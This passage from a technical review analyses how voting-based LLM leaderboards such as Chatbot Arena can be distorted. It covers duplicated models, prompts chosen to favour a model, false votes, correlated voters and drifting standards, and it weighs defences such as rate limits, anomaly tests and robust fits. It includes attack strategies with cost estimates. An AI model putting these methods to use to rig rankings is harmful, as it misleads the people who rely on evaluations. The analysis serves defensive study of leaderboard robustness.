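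### Adding copies of a model

The one-score rule also fails when a model does unusually well or badly against particular opponents. In the thirty-vote example, A led B by 12 points although B had done better against C. If we add an exact copy of C, with the same results against A and B and an even record against C, then A and B have 18.5 wins each and tie for first place. Adding a second copy puts B ahead by about 7.5 points, without changing any of the original votes.

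Fleisig and colleagues connect this weakness to the Borda count, an election rule that scores candidates by how many rivals voters place below them. The Bradley–Terry order also depends on which other models are included, so adding opponents of a kind that one model beats especially often improves its position. A party can exploit the same weakness in a Borda election by nominating extra candidates.

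They tested the effect of duplicating models on the same 55-model dataset they had used to test false votes. For each target model, they found the model whose duplication helped it most and added up to ten copies of that model. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th, and most gains were between one and seven places.

Some of this gain probably comes from duplicating chance results. The experiment copied the recorded votes along with the model, so any chance result in those votes appeared up to eleven times. An average pair has about 67 votes, and chance typically shifts the result of 67 close contests by about four wins. Repeating that shift ten times moves the target by roughly 7 points, and choosing the most favourable of 54 models to copy could raise this to about 15. A company that submitted ten near-identical models would collect new votes, which wouldn't repeat the original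 chance results. Ten copies of an average model would also need about 36,000 votes, over a third of the dataset's size.

Fleisig and colleagues also looked for effects of this kind in the existing ranking. Including or excluding one family of models moved other models by up to four places, and the Claude family had the strongest effect. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some of the changes but not all. For single models, they compared each removal with only five random ones. In a search for the largest effect among 54 models, some removals are likely to change the ranking more than five random ones do, just by chance.

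### Removing models

Retiring a model without deleting its votes does little harm if the Bradley–Terry model holds. A new model can still be compared with a retired one through the models that have faced both. If enough well-connected opponents remain, the new model's score is about as precise as if it had faced every model.

Singh and colleagues warn that retiring models could leave parts of the comparison graph poorly connected. They simulated 2,000 votes among seven models, first with every pair allowed and then with only some. With only some pairs allowed, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order. Both simulations generated votes from a Bradley–Terry model, so the missing pairs introduced no systematic error. But the missing pairs left too few votes connecting some of the models, which raised the effective resistance between them.

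Deleting all of a model's votes is more disruptive. For each of their datasets, Oyarhoseini and colleagues identified the model whose removal they expected to change the order most, deleted every vote involving it, and refitted the scores of the other models.

| Dataset | Share of votes deleted | Competitors that moved | Largest move, in places | Changes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 6.2% | 28 | 10 | 5 |
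| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| MT-bench, human annotators | 30.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 | 6 |
| ATP tennis | 24.1% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The share of votes deleted is a poor predictor of how much the ranking changes. On MT-bench, removing one of six models deleted almost a third of the votes without changing the order of the other five, because their scores were far apart. In basketball, removing one team deleted only 0.5% of the games but changed the ranks of 27 other teams. Those games were almost certainly an important link between groups of teams that otherwise seldom played each other. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that a competitor's connectivity was the best predictor of how much its removal affected the ranking.

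The Chatbot Arena result mixes two effects. Deleting a random 6.2% of the votes would typically shift the rating gap between two models by a quarter of its standard error, or about 3 points for models with an average number of votes. That is enough to swap some closely ranked models on a leaderboard of 64, but it doesn't readily explain a move of ten places.

### Choosing the prompts

A model's strength also depends on what people ask it. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, fitted separate rankings to about 89,000 Arena votes, grouped by the language of the prompt. In the rankings for individual language families, the top five models were on average 5 to 14 places away from their overall positions. One of them, Grok-4, ranked last of 52 models for Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because the analysis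 included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about one vote per model.

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether someone could promote a model by asking questions that suit it and then voting honestly. They found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some models moved with as few as 500 added votes. When they selected prompts by features such as creativity or mathematical content instead, models rose by up to 14 places.

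This method doesn't require the voter to recognise any model or to misreport a preference. However, the size of the gains is doubtful for the same reason as with copied models. A language needed only 20 votes to qualify, which is too few to rank 55 models, so a model's best language may be one in which it was lucky. Copying those votes thousands of times then makes the model look strong. New Hungarian prompts would probably have helped Reka Core less than the copied votes did. The same caution applies to the largest gain in the paper, 45 places, which came from adding copies of a model and then choosing prompts.

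The mix of prompts also changes without any manipulation. Singh and colleagues report that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Since May 2026, Arena has counted comparisons drawn from ordinary chats. These contain longer and harder prompts and more coding, so a model that is good at coding can rise even if neither the model nor voters' opinions of its answers change.

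Retiring a model is more of a problem when the prompts change, because its votes reflect only the old mix of prompts. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task, one common in the first half of the votes and the other in the second. Retiring one model halfway through produced a different order from keeping all four. The example was extreme, because the retired model made up a quarter of the board and another model's chance of beating it fell from 90% on the first kind of task to 20% on the second. The simulation shows that honest votes can produce a different ranking when a model retires, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on Arena.

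### Reweighting by pair frequency

Arena states that its scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities, because the fit gives less weight to each vote on pairs that are compared often. According to Moondra and colleagues, each vote receives the weight 1/P, where P is the share of all votes that compare the same two models. A pair with 1,000 votes therefore has the same total weight as a pair with 10.

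If the Bradley–Terry model holds, reweighting isn't needed to remove bias, since the weighted and unweighted fits approach the same scores as votes accumulate. Otherwise, the unweighted scores depend on how often Arena shows each pair. Reweighting instead gives equal weight to every pair that has met. In the earlier example, a new version would no longer gain points from being paired often with its predecessor.

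Reweighting cannot make up for votes that don't exist. A model that retired in 2024 never meets one released in 2026, so the fit can never represent a leaderboard on which all pairs meet equally often. Copied models can also distort the fit when all pairs have equal weight, because each copy adds new pairs that get full weight. Equal weights also don't correct for the mix of prompts within a pair. The claim that the scores are unbiased therefore holds only for a fixed set of models and prompts in which every pair has some chance of meeting.

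Reweighting also makes the scores less precise. Suppose a model has met half of its opponents 10 times each and the other half 190 times each. It averages 100 votes per opponent, but when opponents are weighted equally, most of the uncertainty comes from those it has met only 10 times. If the models are evenly matched, reweighting multiplies the variance of its score by the ratio of the arithmetic mean of these counts to their harmonic mean, which is 100/19, or 5.3. This makes its standard error 2.3 times as large.

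Reweighting also gives each vote on a rare pair more effect. In this example, compared with the unweighted fit, a false vote added to a pair with 10 votes moves the model's score about nine times as far, and one added to a pair with 190 votes moves it about half as far. A visitor casting false votes on the live site gains little, because rare pairs seldom appear and the average effect per false vote stays about the same. Someone who can choose which recorded votes to drop or flip gains much more. Huang and colleagues found their two decisive deletions using Arena's older, unweighted fit. Unless Arena limits the largest weights, a search using the reweighted fit could find that fewer dropped or flipped votes are enough to reorder leaderboards with very uneven pair counts.

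## The effect of votes that are not independent

Arena computes its confidence intervals as if votes were independent. However, one person may vote many times, people with similar tastes or prompts vote alike, and voters' standards can change from month to month. Such dependence doesn't change the influence formula, because how far a vote moves a gap depends on the two models, the result and the comparison graph, not on who voted. But it makes the intervals too narrow, and a few people can supply many of the votes needed to change a ranking.

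### Votes per person

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 243,329 votes from 90,051 users by January 2024, or 2.7 each. The August 2024 log that Chen and colleagues analysed has 1,795,852 votes from 491,867 voter identifiers, or 3.7 each. A small group of voters cast far more than these averages. On pairs of models whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, about 70 each, while the other 99% averaged 2.5. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) uses a smaller, older Arena dataset with 13,383 users, of whom only 115 had voted at least 25 times. The most active user had written 380 different prompts.

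Arena derives each voter's identifier from the network address, so someone who votes at home and at work counts as two voters, and a whole school behind one address may count as one.

### How repeated votes widen the intervals

Suppose each person casts m votes, and any two votes by the same person have correlation ρ. The variance of an average of these votes is then

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be if all votes were independent. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With 10 votes per person and ρ = 0.1 it is 1.9, so confidence intervals should be about 1.4 times as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which applies the same correction to groups of related test questions, describes a sliding scale. At ρ = 0 nothing changes, and at ρ = 1 each person's ten votes are worth one.

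When people cast different numbers of votes, m must be the average over votes, not over people, because heavy voters account for more of the data. For the August 2024 log this average is at least 17, several times the average per identifier. With ρ = 0.1, that would make the intervals at least 1.6 times as wide.

A correlation of 0.1 between votes by the same person requires strong personal tastes. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each person's score for a model is the shared score plus a personal deviation. If two models are equally good on average and the gap between their scores varies across people with a standard deviation of s logits, two votes by one person on that pair have a correlation of about s²/4. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means a standard deviation of 0.63 logits, or 110 points. A voter one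 standard deviation from the average would choose their preferred model 65% of the time.

The design effect is much smaller on a board with many models, because most of a person's votes have nothing to do with any particular gap. On the balanced leaderboard described earlier, only votes that include one of the two models move the gap between them. If a share q of votes do so, the factor becomes roughly

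1 + (m − 1)qρ,

where ρ is now the correlation between one person's effects on that gap. With 427 equally sampled models, q is about 4/427. Ten votes per person and ρ = 0.1 then widen the intervals by only 0.4%. If m is 17 and the two models appear in a fifth of all pairs, the intervals widen by 15%. This is a derivation from the influence formula and not a measurement, since nobody has published ρ for Arena.

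Clustering is probably more serious on small leaderboards. MT-bench's 58 annotators cast an average of 58 votes each, and about 60% of those votes involve at least one of the top two models. At ρ = 0.1 the intervals would be 2.1 times as wide, and the leader's estimated advantage would fall from 3.6 standard errors to 1.7, which is no longer significant at the 95% level. Changing first place would still take 92 deletions.

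### Resampling by voter

An analyst who has voter identifiers doesn't need to guess ρ. The ordinary variance of a gap is roughly the sum of the squared influences of all votes. To allow for repeated voters, the analyst adds up the influences of each person's votes, squares each total, and sums the squares. Two votes by one person that push the gap equally far in the same direction then add as much variance as four independent votes with the same influence.

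*CoArena* (2026), a design for an arena for comparing AI agents that operate computers, specifies a correction of this kind. It publishes an interval only when there are more judges than fitted scores, because the estimate would otherwise be unreliable. Chiang and colleagues' intervals for Arena allow for errors in the Bradley–Terry model but still treat votes as independent.

A more direct check is to run the bootstrap that Arena used until July 2025 but draw whole voters instead of single votes. Each refit then includes all the votes of every voter drawn, counted twice if the voter is drawn twice. If the gaps vary more across refits than they do when single votes are drawn, the ordinary intervals are too narrow.

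Bakshi and colleagues measured how decisively people choose between related models. Resampling voters gave narrower intervals than resampling whole families of models, so differences between families added more uncertainty to this measurement than people voting more than once did.

The votes scatter more than independent votes should. A standard measure of scatter, which would be about 1 for independent votes that follow the fitted model, was 1.71 in the 2024 data and 1.13 in the 2025 data. Accounting for the extra scatter would make the intervals 1.3 times as wide for 2024 and 1.06 times as wide for 2025.

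Repeated voters are unlikely to cause the excess, since few people judge the same pair many times. The excess is also roughly proportional to the number of votes per pair, which was about 430 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. It would be if each pair's true win rate differed from the fitted one by about two percentage points in both years. Resampling voters would miss most of this error, because every resample contains the same pairs with the same differences from the fitted rates.

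### Voters with shared tastes

People who have never met can still vote alike, and pairwise totals don't show whether they do. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two populations voting on six models. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second has ten equal groups with various rankings. Both populations produce the same result for every pair, so the Bradley–Terry fit returns the same order. In the first population, though, the top three models are the bottom three for 40% of voters. Collecting several votes from each person would reveal the difference, because the first population's votes would fall into two opposite patterns.

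It is harder to say how divided Arena's real voters are. Moondra and colleagues found that roughly 70% of the decisive votes in a 2025 release cancel out, meaning that an opposing vote on the same pair offsets them. They read this as a sign of conflicting groups, but voters who all have the same tastes could produce a similar figure. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, about the share it won in the 2024 log, the remaining third cancels an equal number of its wins, so two thirds of the votes cancel. The cancellation figure is therefore not evidence of separate groups, although the differences between languages may be.

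Gârbacea and colleagues fitted a separate ranking for each of their 115 active users. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 for Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 for Elo ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users. However, users averaged 59 prompts spread over 20 models, or about six votes per model, which gives each score a standard error of about 140 points. Many of these users probably had no finite Bradley–Terry fit. Elo ratings are less erratic with so few votes because they start equal and move in limited steps. A fair comparison would fit rankings to random sets of votes from different people, matched in size to each user's record. If those rankings correlated no better with the overall ranking, the low correlations would be weak evidence that users' tastes differ.

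Shared prompts are another source of dependence. About 9% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied were on answers to prompts marked in the log as recurring often. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of those votes, compared with 17% overall, so these prompts may be easier, or the people who use them may be less demanding.

Differences in taste also affect what a ranking measures. Suppose 70% of voters prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 3 logits. A wins 52.6% of the votes, yet the average preference favours B by 0.2 logits. If each person votes only once, adding voters makes the estimate of the 52.6% more precise but never reveals the average preference. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove how many repeated votes by the same person on the same pair and task are enough to rank by average preference.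 The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average preference that the ranking must resolve. Repeated votes therefore provide information that single votes cannot, although they also widen the intervals.

### Rising standards

Standards drift when voters judge the same answers differently over time. New people joining the site could have caused the rise in "both are bad" votes that Chen and colleagues found, so they followed individual identifiers. Among 24,508 identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of such votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later, the increase was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers also became stricter, and the share among their first votes rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival.

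Chen and colleagues looked for other causes of the rise. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts lowered the main estimate only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. The rise also persisted in the periods between website changes and among models whose typical answer length stayed the same. The log has no prompt text, so prompts that were harder in ways its tags don't record could still account for part of the rise.

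Most of the drift was common to all models. Eighteen frequently judged models rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, but by only 0.19 after subtracting the changes seen on pairs that excluded the model being measured. Shared drift makes votes from the same week resemble one another. When Chen and colleagues allowed only for dependence within pairs, the standard error of the main estimate was 0.07. When they also allowed for dependence within weeks, it was 0.18. Resampling voters would miss weekly changes that affect everyone, so a separate test should resample weeks.

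The drift can still change scores, even though voters' choices between two answers showed no trend in 2024. The stronger model in a pair won an average of 66.5% of the decisive votes that year, while the share of votes in such pairs that were decisive fell from roughly 71% in January to 56% in August. If a pair's win rate stayed at 66.5%, its fitted gap would shrink from about 83 points to 65 because Arena counts "both are bad" as a tie. Two equally good models could therefore appear 18 points apart if one met a weaker opponent in January and the other met the same opponent in August.

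Models near the top were usually released around the same time and receive their votes in the same months, so most of this error should cancel when they are compared with each other. The error matters more when comparing models from different generations. The log ends in August 2024, and there is no published estimate of the drift since then.

### A budget counted in people

In the balanced example with 20,000 votes per model, reversing a 5-point gap took 144 added votes between the two models. If each person casts ten of them, an attacker has to recruit 15 people. On the live site, with 427 equally sampled models, only about one pair in 107 includes either of the two. The other model in that pair is nearly always a third one, which halves the effect of the vote. The attack then needs 288 votes, or 29 people who each go through about 1,070 interactions to cast ten useful votes.

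For votes already on record, the natural test is to delete all of a voter's votes together. The search works as it does for single votes, except that it first adds up the influences of each person's votes on the gap. It then removes the people whose totals most support the current order and refits the scores. Huang and colleagues counted deleted votes rather than voters, as did Oyarhoseini and colleagues.

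The earlier lower bound on deletions also applies to removing people. The squares of the voters' total influences add up to the variance that accounts for repeated voters. To first order, reversing a gap of z standard errors, computed from that variance, therefore requires removing at least about z² people. For MT-bench with ρ = 0.1, this bound is three of the 58 annotators, though the number actually needed could be much higher.

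On a large board, the deletion budget should be about the same whether it is measured in people or votes. Someone who votes ten times on random pairs of 427 models casts an average of 0.09 votes that affect the gap between two given models. Even someone who votes 380 times casts only about 3.6. Removing 264 votes, the number needed for the 5-point gap when direct votes run out, would therefore mean removing nearly 264 people. Far fewer people could be enough if heavy voters saw the leading models unusually often, or if someone had already tried to promote one of them.

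Uneven voting also weakens the theorem that the true scores can be recovered when fewer than half of the voters are Byzantine, because the proof assumes that everyone votes equally often. In the August 2024 log, 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, and at most about 37% of identifiers, probably far fewer, cast half of them. For a method that weights all votes equally, the relevant limit is on the share of votes that are corrupted rather than the share of voters.

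A much smaller group can reverse a close race. Suppose a share ε of the votes on the top two models always go against the leader and for the runner-up. On a large balanced board, this narrows the gap by about 4ε logits, so 1.0% is enough to erase a 7-point lead. If heavy voters in the August 2024 log had cast those votes, about 180 identifiers, or 0.05% of those that voted on the unchanged pairs, would have been enough.

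### Honest groups and coordinated ones

Votes alone cannot show whether a group that votes alike is honest, because a coordinated group can follow instructions to produce any pattern that an honest group's tastes would produce. A test based only on the votes can at most find that a group is unusual.

Honest groups of voters can be large. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, which had collected about 250,000 votes by February 2026. A national digital-skills course that uses the site was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to it that year. If one student in six voted once, the total would double. Students doing the same exercise would write similar prompts on the same day, possibly from one network address, and a filter could easily wrongly flag their votes as a campaign.

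On August 7, 2024, daily traffic in Arena's log rose from about 5,800 votes to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped. A news story, a class or an automated program could have caused this, but the log doesn't contain enough information to determine which.

Even finding groups of voters takes more votes per person than Arena has. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) sorts voters into types using each item's wins minus its losses in each person's votes. For two types of voter and the 129 models in the 2024 log, the proof that this works would require about 850,000 votes per person, although those models form only 8,256 pairs. The method does better in practice than its proof guarantees, but the average identifier in that log has fewer than four votes.

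The text of the answers would help distinguish honest voters who share a taste from a paid group. People who honestly like short answers should favour them from any model, whereas a paid group might favour one model even when its answer is long or wrong. Testing this requires both the text and a way to link each person's votes, and the large public datasets have only one of the two.

| Data | Links votes by the same voter | Includes prompts and answers |
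|---|---|---|
| Arena conversations used by Gârbacea and colleagues | yes, 13,383 users | yes |
| Arena log, April 2023 to August 2024 | yes, 491,867 identifiers | no |
| Arena release, April to July 2025 | no | yes |
| compar:IA | within short sessions only | yes |

Moondra and colleagues used the 2025 Arena release and had to treat each vote as if it came from a different user. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French votes, resampled by vote and by week but notes that neither method accounts for people who vote repeatedly. The only large dataset with voter identifiers is older than any of the models now leading Arena. Arena could measure the effect of repeat voters without publishing anyone's identity by resampling its own records by voter and releasing the resulting intervals beside the current ones.

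## Defences and how much they raise the number of votes needed

An operator can make false votes harder to cast, discard votes that look false, or fit the scores so that odd votes have less effect. It can also report the uncertainty more clearly, so that small changes in the scores mislead fewer readers. Most of these measures also remove honest votes or make the ranking less precise.

### The price of a false vote

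*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack as

⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_preparation.

N is the number of actions the attack takes, and m is the number of actions the site allows per account. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action, and the one-time cost of learning to recognise the target model. On a site with no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so nearly the whole cost is learning to recognise the model, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues put at $440. Arena was never such a site, because it already had bot detection and rate limits.

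Defences can apply to votes or to every prompt, and the attack costs much more if they apply to every prompt. In the simulation, moving ChatGPT-4o from first place to second took 557 votes on the target but 35,000 prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that passing a challenge such as a CAPTCHA costs one cent, and that an account costs a dollar and allows 50 actions. If both rules apply only to votes, the attack needs 12 accounts and costs about $18 on top of preparation. If they apply to every prompt, it needs 700 accounts and costs $1,050, but honest visitors who only want to chat face the same obstacles.

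Rejecting previously used prompts, or giving votes on them less weight, is a more expensive obstacle for attackers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing for each new prompt costs about $2.20, or $77,000 for 35,000 prompts. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that nothing learned from one prompt helps with the next.

They suggest setting the limit m from the behaviour of honest users, for example at the median number of queries. A strict limit would discard many votes on Arena, where the most active 1% of identifiers in the 2024 log cast about 70 votes each and 22% of the total. A lifetime limit of three votes would remove 21% of all votes from that group alone. For a fixed gap between two models, the number of corrupted votes needed to reorder them is proportional to their honest votes, so losing a fifth of the honest votes also lowers the number needed by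 a fifth. Daily limits discard fewer honest votes, but they mostly slow an attack down.

Requiring a login raises the price of an account, though it may also change who votes and what they ask. In January 2025 Arena was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA to its existing defences. Arena (2026), in a help page updated in April, says visitors can explore the site without an account. The page lists several modes that require an account, but the anonymous battles that supply most votes are not among them. Accounts also have higher rate limits. In the cost formula, the account cost per action is c_account divided by m, so higher limits partly offset the benefit of a login by raising m.

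### Filters that Arena has added

In July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters. One limits the number of votes kept on the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes. The other discards conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's name, which account for less than 4%.

That September, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". It described the targets as people who vote arbitrarily, so the filter may work better against careless voters than against a deliberate campaign. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently across all votes, and the rankings hardly changed. In March it restricted voting on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Until then, other members of its Discord community could vote too.

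Arena has drawn comparisons from ordinary chats since March 2026 and began counting them in May. These comparisons probably have some extra protection, because that chat mode requires a login. But Arena hasn't published how many votes the anomaly filter removes, or how many false votes would now get through, so nobody outside the company can say how far these measures have raised the number of votes needed.

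### Detecting dishonest voters

Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose an anomaly test based on the probability that an honest voter would have cast each vote in a person's record. The test adds up −2 times the logarithms of these probabilities, so a record full of unlikely votes gets a high total. It then simulates many honest records of the same length and flags the person if fewer than 1% of them have a total at least as high. Huang and colleagues measure the test's success by how many false votes one account can cast before it is flagged. Like the limit m in the cost formula, detection doesn't change how many false votes the attack needs, but it spreads them over more accounts.

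The test identified voters who chose at random whenever the target model was absent. It provides much less evidence of manipulation when false votes agree with the expected results. In a close contest, the two choices are about equally likely, so they add similar amounts to the total.

False alarms are a problem even when the test works. If Arena had applied it to all 491,867 identifiers in the 2024 log, up to about 4,900 honest ones would have failed by chance. The previous section estimated that about 180 heavy voters could erase a 7-point lead. Even if the test caught all of them, 96% of the flagged identifiers would be honest. The share could be higher, because people with unusual tastes or prompts also produce unlikely records.

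Huang, Nasr and colleagues also considered publishing slightly wrong scores. A dishonest voter who relies on the published scores would follow the errors in them, while honest voters would not. In their experiments, adding more noise to the scores improved detection of dishonest voters but moved models further from their proper ranks.

This trade-off looks poor at the top of Arena. If each reader saw a different version of the scores, with noise that had a standard deviation of 5 points added to each score, about one reader in six would see the top two models in the wrong order. Noise of that size typically shifts the gap between two models by 7 points, which changes the expected result of a vote by only one percentage point. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of votes from the same person. Noise large enough to be useful would make the top of the ranking almost unreadable.

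Min and colleagues tested a simpler rule that discards a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical responses in a row, including abstentions. This removed 80% of the gain from the strategy of voting only when the target appears and abstaining otherwise. The rule has little effect on honest voters, since few would give the same response 100 times in a row, and users who only abstain have no votes to discard.

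Fleisig and colleagues suggest limiting how many comparisons a person can view without voting, for the same reason. They also recommend checking whether a person's votes always help one model, since honest votes on other pairs should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. This check can find a pattern even when each vote is plausible. It needs a reasonably long voting record, and they note that it works best if voters have verified accounts.

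### Filtering improbable votes

Operators can also filter votes one at a time, without knowing who cast them. Min and colleagues discarded any vote for a model that was too unlikely to win according to the existing scores. The table shows how many places the target still gained, on average, from 20,000 interactions.

| Discards wins with a chance below | Voting on every pair, using the vote file | Voting on every pair, using published scores | Voting on the target only |
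|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Without a filter, an attacker who voted on every pair raised the target model 6 places after 10,000 interactions, and one who voted only on the target raised it 3. The strictest filter roughly doubled the number of interactions needed for those gains. Doubling the honest votes on two models a fixed distance apart would also double the number of corrupted votes needed to reverse their order, without discarding anyone's vote.

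The strictest filter affects only pairs more than 147 points apart, because at smaller gaps the weaker model has at least a 30% chance of winning. Arena's top ten models are within 26 points of one another, so the filter would never remove a vote between them.

When two models' scores are far enough apart, this defence discards every vote for the weaker model, honest or not. A model rated 200 points below another should still win about 24% of their matchups. Discarding those wins makes the stronger model's record look perfect, which tends to push their scores further apart.

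According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Huang and colleagues recommend that operators screen ratings for outliers. The two votes that decided first place in their Chatbot Arena data are natural candidates for screening, but a fair rule would also have to screen the other leading model's surprising losses. Reviewing the answers themselves would be better than relying on the scores, because it can show whether a vote was mistaken or a strong model answered badly.

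### Why robust fits help little

Robust estimators are meant to limit the effect of bad data without identifying who supplied it. They work well when bad observations lie far from the good ones, but a false vote between two close models looks the same as an honest one.

Suppose A and B have met 10,000 times and A has won 5,100. If someone adds 300 false wins for B, B leads by 5,200 to 5,100. A trimmed fit that discards the least probable 5% of these votes will remove 515 of A's honest wins, because A now seems weaker, and extend B's lead to 5,200 against 4,585. On a full leaderboard, trimming would mostly remove upsets between distant models, which would harm honest voters as much as the filter above does.

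A gentler approach reduces the weight of surprising votes instead of discarding them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) does this by adding a penalised correction term for each comparison. With a penalty of λ per unit of correction, minimising over the correction has the same effect as capping each vote's residual at λ, much as Huber's method caps large errors in ordinary regression.

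Capping residuals at 0.5 can at most double the number of false votes needed, because no vote has a residual above 1. The cap doesn't weaken direct votes between equal models, whose residuals are already 0.5. It also distorts honest results unless the method corrects for this. If a model wins 76% of its votes against one opponent, the ordinary fit puts it 200 points ahead and the capped fit puts it 291 ahead. A lower cap also distorts close contests. At 0.4, a record of 51 wins to 49 produces a gap of 82 points instead of 7.

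Maximum-score methods, such as Zhang and Chen's, go further and choose the ranking that agrees with the most votes. A surprising vote then counts no more than any other, and votes on other pairs cannot swap two neighbours in the ranking. But these methods also ignore the honest evidence from other pairs, which makes them far more fragile than the Bradley–Terry fit for close neighbours. A 7-point lead gives an expected record of 51 to 49 on an Arena pair with 100 votes, so two false votes would level it. Reversing the same lead under the Bradley–Terry fit takes about 436 votes on a balanced board.

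The pruning algorithm and Byzantine spectral ranking remove whole pairs or voters instead of assessing single votes, but they require many more votes per pair or per person than Arena has.

These methods also treat disagreement as a sign of error. If most voters prefer one style of answer and a minority consistently prefers another, the minority's votes will look like outliers where the two groups disagree. Discarding those votes makes the data fit a single ranking better, but the ranking then represents fewer people.

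### Protecting against copied models and selected prompts

False votes are not the only threat, since someone can also shift a ranking by submitting copies of a model or choosing prompts that suit it. Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing the submission of many similar models at once. They also tested a change to the fit, based on a version of the Borda count that gives lower places on a ballot much less weight. It first ranks the models by their head-to-head results, then multiplies each model's wins by

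(1 − β) + β/r,

where r is the model's place in that preliminary ranking. At β = 0 this is the ordinary fit. The table shows the effect on the gains from adding ten copies of the most helpful model.

| β | Largest gain, in places | Average gain, in places | Kendall's tau with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
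| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain but slightly increases the average one. This setting also reorders about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models even without manipulation.

The reweighting also widens the gap between first and second place. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying a model's wins by w multiplies its odds against every opponent by w, which adds 174 · ln w points to its score. At β = 0.75, first place in the preliminary ranking has a weight of 1 and second place has 0.625, so the gap between them grows by 82 points. The leader would look very secure, although the votes contain no new evidence in its favour. First place would depend mostly on the preliminary ranking, which could itself be close.

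To counter selected prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally. Extra Hungarian prompts would then not increase Hungarian's total weight. However, equal weights give votes in small groups much more influence. With 100,000 votes in 40 languages, each language would count as much as 2,500 ordinary votes, so each vote in a language with only 20 votes would have 125 times the average weight. An operator would need to merge small groups or cap their weight.

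They also outline a fit in which similar answers to similar prompts share part of their score, so repeating a comparison has less and less effect. They describe the mathematics of this fit but do not test it.

### Publishing ties and budgets

A small change in the scores can mislead readers only if the leaderboard presents it as meaningful. Treating models with overlapping intervals as tied for first raised the number of deletions needed in the Chatbot Arena data from 2 to 29. Arena now publishes a rank spread, but it still sorts models by raw rank, so the most visible number on the page can change whenever two scores cross.

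An operator could also publish the number of corrupted votes needed to change each place. Arena doesn't do this, but a rough estimate requires only the scores and vote counts. The next table uses the October 2025 figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 54,000 votes), a Claude Opus 4.1 model (about 21,000) and a Claude Sonnet 4.5 model (about 6,000). It assumes unweighted votes and opponents of similar strength.

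| Lead | Points | Standard errors | Added direct votes that erase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over Opus | 5 | 1.8 | 220 |
| Gemini over Sonnet | 6 | 1.3 | 98 |
| Opus over Sonnet | 1 | 0.2 | 14 |

Sonnet took the fewest corrupted votes to move into first place, although Opus had a higher score. The published number of votes needed to change the leader should therefore be the minimum across all rivals, not just the number for the second-place model.

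The budget should also appear beside the lead in standard errors. If the budget is 14 votes but the lead is only 0.2 standard errors, the order is uncertain even without corruption. If the lead were several standard errors and the budget were still small, the ranking would be statistically clear but easy to corrupt. The method in *Certified Corruption Budgets* could replace these approximations with guaranteed minimums, though it may be unable to certify any order for close pairs.

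### Evidence of real manipulation

In January 2025, Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard with false votes. An anonymous bettor has claimed to have manipulated it with automated votes and won at least $10,000 on prediction markets. Arena responded that its protections filter out such votes. The bettor's claim is unconfirmed, and checking it would require voter records and filtering decisions that Arena doesn't publish.

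Prediction markets give people a financial incentive to manipulate the leaderboard. Struct, a site with data on prediction markets, lists a market on whether a Google model would have the highest Arena text score on December 31, 2025. It attracted about $6 million of trading from 12,396 traders. One person could win only a fraction of that, but the cost estimates above range from $440 to $77,000. Even a small, brief change in scores could decide the bet, because the market's rules use the highest score at noon on a single day and ignore the confidence intervals. Settling such bets on an average over several weeks, or treating models with overlapping intervals as tied, would reduce the reward for a brief change in the lead.

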